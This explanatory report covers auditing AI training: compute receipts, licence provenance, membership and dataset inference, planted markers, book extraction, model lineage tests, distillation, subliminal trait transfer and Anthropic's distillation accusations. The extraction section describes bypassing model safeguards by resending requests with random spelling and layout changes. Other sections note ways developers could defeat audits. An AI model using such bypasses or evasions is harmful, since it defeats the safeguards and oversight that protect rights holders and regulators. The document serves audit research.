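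The developer could add a statement of purpose to the receipt before the run starts. The signature would show that nobody changed the statement later, which is an improvement on the labels in a scheduler log, but it wouldn't show that the statement was true. An auditor could look for clues about the purpose in the code and data, though this takes judgement and may be inconclusive.

Rule drafters could instead replace the purpose with a condition that hardware can check. For example, the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees suggests encrypting a model's weights so that only specified chips can decrypt them. An exemption could require this encryption for every model trained on exempted chips, and allow only exempted chips to run it. If the hardware were secure, this would keep the safety team's models out of commercial products, but the product team could still copy the web-page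 filter.

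## Can training data be traced from records or from the finished model?

A hardware receipt can identify the file that a chip trained on, but not where the text in the file came from or what its licence allows. For that, an auditor needs the developer's data records. If these are missing or unreliable, the auditor can get some evidence from the model itself, because a model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than other text. The difference is rarely large enough to establish whether a single document was in the training data. Auditors can test for a whole collection this way, but only if they have similar text that the model did not train on for comparison.

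### How text loses its licence

A well-kept dataset has a manifest that lists its files with their hashes, sources and licences. Suppose the fictional developer's research-only collection has one, and the storage system logs which accounts and jobs read the files. If the job that assembled the commercial model's training data read the research-only folder, the collection probably went into that data, although a later filter may have removed it. If no such job read the folder, the auditor still has to check whether anyone copied the files elsewhere first.

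After that, the text passes through several programs that can separate it from its licence tag. If the same article is in the research-only collection and on a public website, the program that removes duplicates keeps one copy, often the first it read, along with that copy's tag. Filters then write the surviving documents to new files, which contain only text unless a programmer chose to carry over each document's source. Some developers also have a language model rewrite documents as cleaner prose or as questions and answers, which changes their hashes so that they no longer match any in the manifest.

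Re-hosting a dataset can replace its licence tag with a false one. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA among the models trained on it.

Developers could prevent most of these losses within their own systems by giving each document an identifier, keeping it through every step, and listing all the sources of any merged duplicates. If the commercial model's 15 trillion tokens came from 15 billion documents, 16-byte identifiers would take up 240 gigabytes, adding 0.4% to the about 60 terabytes of text.

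The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the largest public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, but not individual works. The research-only collection makes up 0.01% of the commercial model's training data, so the developer might never have to name it. The summary is more useful for catching contradictions, for example if a developer leaves out a website that access logs show it scraped heavily.

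### What audits of licence labels found

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) examined 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and that more than half of the licence labels were wrong.

More recent figures are no better. According to figures that Jewitt and colleagues cite, 74.7% of datasets and 65.0% of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that developers declared the training datasets for only 7.1% of the site's 1.9 million models. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models came with the full licence text and the required notices, compared with 74.2% of software applications on GitHub.

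Jewitt and colleagues then followed licences along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases. Permissive licences such as MIT remained in place through to the application 95.1% of the time, but no category of licence with stricter conditions did so more than 7% of the time. For example, the creators of wukong100m, an image and text dataset, forbid commercial use, but none of the 89 models built on it carries that restriction.

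ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-documented case of research-only data reaching a model that businesses may use. Its distributors make users accept an access agreement that limits use to non-commercial research and education, and Jewitt and colleagues count the standard version of ImageNet as having no declared licence. Meta trained a model called ConvNeXt on ImageNet and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A business that checked only ConvNeXt's licence would have no reason to suspect a restriction. Jewitt and colleagues found 243 models trained on ImageNet and traced them to 1,709 applications.

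These audits show that an auditor can't treat a permissive label as evidence that the underlying data was free to use. They don't show how many developers broke a licence, because they compare labels, and lawyers disagree about whether a condition on using a dataset also binds a model trained on it. They also cover only models whose developers declare their training data, which leaves out most leading commercial models.

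### Testing a single document

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined membership inference as determining from a model's responses whether a particular record was in its training data. For a language model, the simplest test statistic is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A low loss may mean that the model was trained on the text, or just that the text is easy to predict.

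To separate the two, an auditor can compare the target model with a reference model that didn't train on the text:

score = average log *p* under the target model − average log *p* under the reference model

An easy text is easy for both models, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Researchers usually report such a score's performance as an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

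Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried LiRA, one of the strongest known tests, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. LiRA uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without, and calculates which group the target model resembles more. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Even with 128 reference models for each test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model made only one pass over its data in training, as is common in large training runs. Training 128 reference models the size of the fictional developer's commercial model, at 26 days each, would occupy all of the developer's chips for nine years.

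Tests that need less compute do about as well on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion weights and public training data. It matched the training texts with other texts of similar wording and, where possible, similar quality and date. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them was among the oldest and simplest, and only adjusts the model's loss on a text for how well a standard program can compress that text. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. One exception was a set of school maths problems, on which five leading tests reached an average AUC of 0.97 with the largest model.

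*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the exact order of OLMo 2's training data, so the researchers could repeat a 50-billion-token stage of the smallest model's training with a few passages replaced by their own documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The model from the institute's original run, trained on the same data except for the replacements, served as a nearly ideal reference.

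When a document was new to the model and inserted only once, it gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The probability of a typical token rose by only about 2%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A statistic that allows for random variation between tokens caught 8.8%. Adding a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%, but that requires comparison documents of every type. An outside auditor would also lack such a good reference model.

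Even these figures overstate the test's reliability if few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. At a detection rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags about 8 of the 200 and 998 of the others, so more than 99% of the documents it flags were not used in training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that LiRA was much less precise when training texts were rare, though it was still useful for ranking texts.

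Repeated documents are much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of scientific papers after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the larger figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. Later training weakens the signal. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by its end. Post-training left 89% of the average effect in place, though, so turning a base model into a chatbot would not remove the evidence.

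A positive result is also weaker evidence of a licence breach than it might seem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. They describe a developer discrediting an auditor's result before a judge by showing how often the test fails on similar texts. The result would also look the same whether the fictional developer trained on the public web copy of an article or the research-only copy.

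### Pooling the evidence from a collection

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection of data. It combines weak signals from many items in the collection, so it can work even when the signal from any single item is too weak to show whether the developer used that item.

Suppose an auditor has a membership test that flags 5% of training texts and 1% of others, and applies it to a collection of 10,000 documents:

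| What happened | Share flagged | Documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't use the collection | 1% | 100 |
| The developer used all of it | 5% | 500 |
| The developer used a tenth of it | 5% of 1,000 and 1% of 9,000 | 140 |
| The developer didn't use it, but its date or style raises the false rate | 5% | 500 |

If the developer didn't use the collection and the documents are independent of one another, the number flagged has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). A result of 500 is 40 standard deviations above the expected 100, which rules out chance. Use of only a tenth of the collection would still be detectable, with an expected count four standard deviations above 100.

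The last row is a problem because the auditor measured the 1% false rate on a different group of documents. If those were newer or in a different style, the false rate for this collection could be 5% even though the developer never used it. The auditor would again see 500 flagged documents and couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on the collection or its age or style had caused the flags. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it reduces only random error and this error is systematic. Testing 100,000 documents would give 5,000 flagged documents in both cases.

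Differences of this size are realistic. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching texts by quality, date and wording, the AUC of individual tests changed by up to 0.42. The AUC rose in some cases and fell in others, so an auditor couldn't correct for the mismatch by subtracting a standard amount.

Banaei and colleagues found a subtler cause. Most of the text they inserted came from scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. This general effect improved predictions of papers they never inserted by almost twice as much as inserting a typical paper improved predictions of that paper. When they compared 13 papers that were never in the data with posts from a question-and-answer website, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

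With the nearly ideal reference model, 13 properly matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting use, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the publicly downloadable version of OLMo 2 from before the training stage, the number rose to 87. Many licensed collections contain thousands of documents, so either number would be easy to reach. Finding the matching documents is harder, since they must be as similar as possible to the collection and it must be certain that the developer did not use them.

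Limited access to the model can be another obstacle. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which proposed the method for language models, assumes a trusted arbiter, such as law enforcement, who can see the probabilities a model gives to each token, but many commercial services show only the finished text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a method that doesn't need the probabilities, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection.

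### Can a membership test ever prove use?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests can't give convincing evidence about a commercial model. A fair accusation requires knowing how often the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the disputed text. Estimating that requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had been trained on everything except that text. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

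Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. Texts published after the model's training ended cannot be in its data, but they mention later events and differ from earlier texts in other ways. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces these differences, but this works only for texts from those few weeks, and developers' stated cutoff dates aren't always accurate.

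An author could also compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Drafts tend to be less polished, so a model may predict them less well even if it never trained on the final version. Publication also leads other people to write about the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the published version better, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

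This argument is persuasive for an outsider with no control over the training data, but weaker for a regulator who can order the developer to help. Banaei and colleagues got a valid comparison because they chose the documents by coin toss before training, and a regulator could require a developer to do the same with a sample of documents. But a regulator with that much access could also search the training data directly, and would then use membership tests mainly to check whether the developer had handed over all of it.

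### Planting random markers

An owner can also create a valid comparison without the developer's help by choosing at random what to publish. Suppose a publisher draws one string at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, it ranks all 1,000 strings by a model's loss on them, lowest first. If the developer didn't train the model on the page, the published string is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. In general, if the owner counts a place in the top *k* of *N* strings as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*.

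The bound holds whatever else the developer trained on and however odd the model is, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. This requires the publisher to have drawn the string at random, which it could prove by lodging a hash of the list and the choice with a third party. The bound also requires that nobody copies the string to other pages, but a meaningless string in a page's code is much less likely to be copied than the name of a fictional wizard.

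Some documents already contain suitable strings, such as the hashes and shortened web addresses common in computer code and online discussions. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) generated 127 random alternatives in the same format for each real string. Using 100 real strings from each collection, they tested OLMo 7B and three Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. For every collection in the training data, the result had at most a 0.31% probability of arising by chance. For collections outside it, the lowest probability was 6.6%, which is too high to support an accusation.

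This makes it possible to test collections whose owners never planned for it, but the alternatives must match the format exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated them in a slightly different format, for example by changing the capitalization, the test produced false positives. A hash may also appear on many websites, in which case a positive result shows that the developer trained on the hash, but perhaps not that the hash came from the collection in question.

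A marker can also be a watermark, a statistical pattern spread through the wording of a text. One type makes words from a secret, randomly chosen half of the vocabulary slightly more frequent, and a model trained on enough of this text also uses those words more often. In the method from *Perturb Your Data* (2025), the owner instead paraphrases a text several times, publishes one version and keeps the others private for comparison.

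A watermark is more likely than a hidden string to survive changes to the text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports that its watermark was still detectable after further training on other text. But that paper and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) both deal with fine-tuning, where one dataset can be a large share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite detection of watermarks that covered as little as 5% of the training text. The fictional research-only collection, with its 1.5 billion tokens, would be 5% of a 30-billion-token fine-tuning set, but it is only 0.01% of the commercial model's pre-training data.

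Markers could also distinguish otherwise identical copies. If the owner of the research-only collection gave each licensee a version with different random strings, a positive test would show whose version had reached the model. The fictional developer couldn't then claim that it had found the text on a public website. But an owner has to plant markers before the developer collects the data, and a developer that knows what to look for can remove them. Deduplication may also delete a string that appears on every page.

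### Extracting the text itself

If a model can reproduce several pages of a book from a short prompt, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation. Unlike membership tests, extraction therefore doesn't need a comparison group if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt doesn't contain it. In the standard laboratory test, researchers give a model 50 tokens of a text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

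Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get whole books out of four commercial models of 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the rest, and kept asking the model to continue. Their statistic was the share of the book that came back in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter book, the best results were:

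| Model | Share of the book extracted | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Bypassing safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Ordinary request |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Ordinary request |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Bypassing safeguards |

Sending the same request repeatedly with random changes to its spelling and layout bypassed the models' safeguards after 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

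Harry Potter is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation in models that anyone can download. The largest Llama 3.1 model it tested had memorised most of several books but little of many others. A failed extraction is therefore very weak evidence that a developer didn't use a text. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well LiRA detected it, so both methods are worth trying.

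Extraction is least likely to work on the specialist collections that research-only licences often cover, because a collection may appear only once in the training data. A famous novel appears many times, in full and in quotations.

### What courts have accepted

Two American rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the writers who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. The companies' files and messages, disclosed during the lawsuits, showed that the companies had used the books, so the writers didn't need a membership test to prove it.

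In *Bartz*, the judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The outcome depended on where the books had come from, which no test of the finished model could have shown, because a pirated copy and a purchased copy contain the same words.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court relied on song lyrics extracted from ChatGPT with simple prompts. It concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and ruled that both the outputs and the memorised lyrics inside the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI has appealed. The simplicity of the prompts may matter in future cases, because a developer can argue that thousands of attempts to bypass its safeguards don't reflect normal use.

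None of these three rulings depended on a membership score. Planted markers would probably be easier to defend in court than an ordinary membership test, because an expert could state the false positive rate and briefly explain why it holds.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The best-known example is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it used in the app and in services sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, and to confirm the deletion in writing.

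Under that wording, the regulator doesn't have to show how much the improper data contributed, but it does need a list of every model developed with the data, including discarded versions, backups and later models that started from the same weights. Only the company's lineage records can reliably supply that list. The written confirmation is the company's own statement, which a regulator can do little to check without access to the company's storage. Everalbum agreed to these terms, so no court examined whether the Commission could have imposed them.

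The burden of deletion can be very large compared with the amount of data involved. If the fictional developer had used the research-only collection, an order with the same wording would require it to delete the whole commercial model because of 0.01% of the training data. Replacing the model would occupy all the developer's chips for almost a month, not counting post-training. The *Bartz* settlement was narrower, requiring Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but letting it keep its models.

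A developer might offer to remove the data's influence by training the model further, a technique called unlearning. This costs less than retraining without the collection, but the regulator would have to judge whether it had worked. A low membership score for an individual document would be weak evidence of removal, since even the test with a nearly ideal reference model missed 96% of the documents that Banaei and colleagues had inserted once. Retraining gives a much clearer result if the records are good enough to find every copy of the collection.

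## How do earmarked resources pass from one model to another?

Deleting or retraining a model doesn't undo its influence on other models. A developer can build one model with exempted chips or research-only data, then use it to make the model it sells. The second model's own training run may use only unrestricted resources. If the fictional developer's safety team trains a model on exempted chips, the product team could train that model's weights further, merge them with another model's weights, train a new model on its answers, have it write synthetic training data, or use it to grade another model's work.

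### Reusing the weights

Further training is the simplest route. The product team copies the safety team's weights, trains them on new data and deploys the result, so every exempted chip-hour that went into the original weights also contributed to the deployed ones. This is easy to find with good records, because the training job has to load the original weights, which leaves an entry in the storage log, and a chain of receipts would link the two runs.

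Merging combines the weights of several models without any training. It usually works only for models fine-tuned from the same base. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.540 in the commercial model and 0.510 in the safety team's model. A merge that is three quarters commercial and one quarter safety gives 0.5325.

Merging two models with 100 billion weights each takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, or 0.3 milliseconds at one chip's peak speed, though moving the files takes much longer. The job is too small to show up in a compute total, and it can run on an ordinary processor that the AI chips' scheduler doesn't cover. The best evidence would be a storage log showing that one job read two sets of weights and wrote a third.

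An auditor who has the base model and both parent models can also calculate the mixing proportions accurately from the merged weights, unless the developer trained the merged model much further. Many different mixtures could have moved the one weight in this example by 0.0325 from the base, but the same proportions must also fit billions of other weights.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If the records are missing, an auditor can test whether two models started from the same random weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. Independently trained models would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order.

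The basic test shuffles one model's units many times and counts how often a shuffled version resembles the other model at least as closely as the original does. If none of 999 shuffled versions comes that close, the p-value (the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent) is 1 in 1,000. A faster version of the test can give much smaller p-values without more shuffling.

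Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The auditor sets the false alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. At a threshold of one in a million, 10,000 comparisons of unrelated models would produce 0.01 false alarms on average.

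A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't affect performance. A second test still works after shuffling because it first matches units that behave alike. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be for 141 pairs of independent models, and were almost zero for related pairs. However, 141 pairs are too few to confirm a false alarm rate far below 1%.

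Both tests require the weights of both models, which a company will rarely hand over voluntarily. The tests also detect any common ancestor, so if the safety team and the product team both started from the company's unrestricted base model, the result will be positive even if neither team used the other's work. The auditor would also need to compare both models with the base and look for changes they share.

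These tests cannot detect distillation. The student model has its own random starting weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher.

### Learning from a model's outputs

In distillation, the student model usually trains on the teacher's answers, but if the developer controls the teacher, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Other synthetic data includes exercises, cleaned-up web pages and imaginary conversations, which developers often mix with human text. A grader scores the student's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the grader affects the student's weights even if the student never trains on text the grader wrote.

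Inside one company, an inference log can show that a job loaded the teacher model and wrote a dataset, and a training receipt can show that the student model read the same dataset. But synthetic text can lose the record of its origin as easily as other text loses its licence tag. When one model grades another's outputs during training, even less evidence may remain, since nobody needs to keep the scores afterwards. The auditor would then depend on a record that the training job loaded the grader or called it over the network.

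| Route | Most useful record | What remains in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Storage log of which job read the weights | Closely related weights |
| Merging | A job that reads two sets of weights and writes one | A mixture of both parents' weights |
| Distillation | Teacher's inference log and the student's data receipt | Similar answers, but unrelated weights |
| Synthetic data | The same, if each text keeps its generator's name | Weaker similarities, especially in a large mixture |
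| Grading | The training job's calls to the grader | Some of the grader's preferences |

### Comparing outputs

An auditor without access to the weights can check whether two models give unusually similar answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models short random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match. The test avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

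Unrelated models' outputs also match sometimes, so the auditor needs control models. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts, a commercial model's outputs match those of its suspected parent 42% of the time and those of the most similar control model 30% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap. However, the gap could also arise because the suspected parent and the commercial model were trained on similar data that the control models weren't trained on.

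In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 5–10% of the pairs the method flagged as related were unrelated (a precision of 90–95%), and it missed 10–20% of the related pairs (a recall of 80–90%). A larger share of the flagged pairs would be unrelated if related pairs were rarer than in these experiments. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

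Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy further training can remove the similarity. They didn't design the test to withstand a developer that deliberately disguises its model. They developed it for fine-tuning and similar light changes, so its error rates may not apply to distillation.

*Stemma* (2026) proposes a test for cases where the suspect model returns only text. The auditor needs the source model's scores for every possible next token, which the source model's owner can provide. The test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to recognise the auditor's questions and change its answers, although a developer that expects an audit has an obvious reason to do so.

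### Watermarking the teacher

The owner of a teacher can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking everything the teacher writes, for example with the type of watermark that favours a secret half of the vocabulary. In a common version, a secret key and the preceding text determine a new half before each token. A model that never saw the watermarked text should then choose from the secret half 50% of the time. If a tester counts *G* such choices among *T* tokens, the test statistic is

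*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A *z* of 4 has a false positive rate of about 1 in 30,000. If the student chooses from the secret half 51% of the time, the tester needs about 40,000 tokens to expect a *z* of 4, or about 160,000 if the student does so 50.5% of the time. These figures assume that the tokens are independent, so the tester should count repeated phrases only once.

An exemption could require the safety team to watermark the output of every model it trains on exempted chips, and give the key to an auditor. The auditor would then be able to detect whether the product team had trained a model on a lot of that output. Watermarking would be less useful for code or short answers, which offer fewer choices of wording, and useless for a grader that returns only numbers. A positive result wouldn't prove that anyone had broken a rule on purpose, since the product team might have collected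 the text from a public website.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from training data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and they also demonstrated it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

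*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the same procedure in more detail. The student and the teacher start as copies of the same model. Researchers filter the teacher's answers to remove any visible reference to the trait, fine-tune the student on 10,000 of them, and then ask the student 50 questions about its preferences.

That shared base appeared to be essential, as Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. They also showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns from any of the teacher's outputs.

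More recent experiments suggest that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and other properties of small models, and compared each student with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median gain in the probability of naming the animal, for those students only.

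| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

The 19% in the third row is 5,010 students, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. A few gained a lot, up to 61 points. But most of the models had only 160 million weights, so the percentages may be quite different for commercial models.

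Part of the effect comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. They also produced the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so they disagree that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on.

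In another experiment, the student wrote all of its own training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token, but the preference still passed to the student. Some of it passed between copies of the same model even when the training signal excluded animal names. A grader that returns one score per answer gives the student much less information than these probabilities do, so the result doesn't show that ordinary grading transmits traits equally well.

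The fictional developer's safety and product teams probably start from the same company model, so a shared base is the normal case. An auditor who read a dataset of numbers from the safety team's model would find nothing suspicious, and a filter for forbidden topics wouldn't remove anything. The auditor would have to know which model generated the data.

Testing a student model for its teacher's traits is an unreliable way to tell whether it learned from that teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait can miss the transfer. If the two models were built on different base models, finding no trait at all is very weak evidence that the student never learned from the teacher.

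### The distillation of Claude

The best-documented dispute about distillation between companies began on February 23, 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic forbids this use and doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made similar accusations on a much larger scale:

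| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
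| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic's logs contained the requests and information such as network addresses and payment methods. In February, the company said accounts linked to DeepSeek sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same users on their own services.

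The content of the requests suggested their purpose. Some requests attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is useful for training a model to reason. Others used Claude as a reward model by asking it to grade answers against a list of criteria. In September, Anthropic said that most of the exchanges it had traced to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean up data Zhipu had already collected from Claude.

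If Anthropic described its logs accurately, this is strong evidence that someone was collecting training material. Outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also supports restrictions on exporting chips to China and presented the campaigns as an argument for them.

The logs are much weaker evidence about the resulting models, because they end when Claude sends its answer. They can't show how many answers a company kept after filtering, which model it trained on them, or how good that model would have been without them. Suppose MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, or 13 billion tokens in total. They would make up less than 0.1% of a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens but 43% of a fine-tuning set of 30 billion, and the logs would be the same in both cases.

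The number of exchanges can also be misleading. Resellers mixed requests for distillation with those of unrelated customers, and one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to the September report, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's, but it may have saved only some of those answers for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, instead bought transcripts from outside vendors, and Anthropic's logs would record those conversations as ordinary use by somebody else.

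Anthropic came closest to connecting requests with a particular model in the MiniMax case. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SenseTime may have left better evidence, because it reportedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests can show how a company used the data it got from Claude.

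Anthropic went further in both reports. In February, it claimed that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September, it said that Alibaba had distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It did not explain how it had traced Claude's answers to those versions. Alibaba's training records could show which versions were trained on them. Measuring how much the answers helped would probably require training a comparable model without them.

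None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Liu (2026) wrote in the CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that the network had asked all three for comment, but included no reply.

China's government responded later, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which the company released in July. The Chinese commerce ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had also pointed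 to the lack of evidence.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out very soon after the leading American ones. This is a weak argument against distillation if a company can switch to a new teacher model within a day, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, although training on that model's answers takes longer.

On September 8, American agencies including the FBI named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted material from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

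### How much of the teacher counts

Even with complete records, the exempted share of a distilled model depends on whether its teacher's compute counts. Suppose the fictional developer trains a teacher with 10^25 FLOP, 20% of it on exempted chips. The developer then uses 10^23 FLOP to generate training data with the teacher and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student, all on unrestricted chips.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Exempted FLOP | Exempted share |
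|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training and data generation | 5.1 × 10^24 | 0 | 0% |
| The same, plus the whole teacher | 1.51 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 13% |

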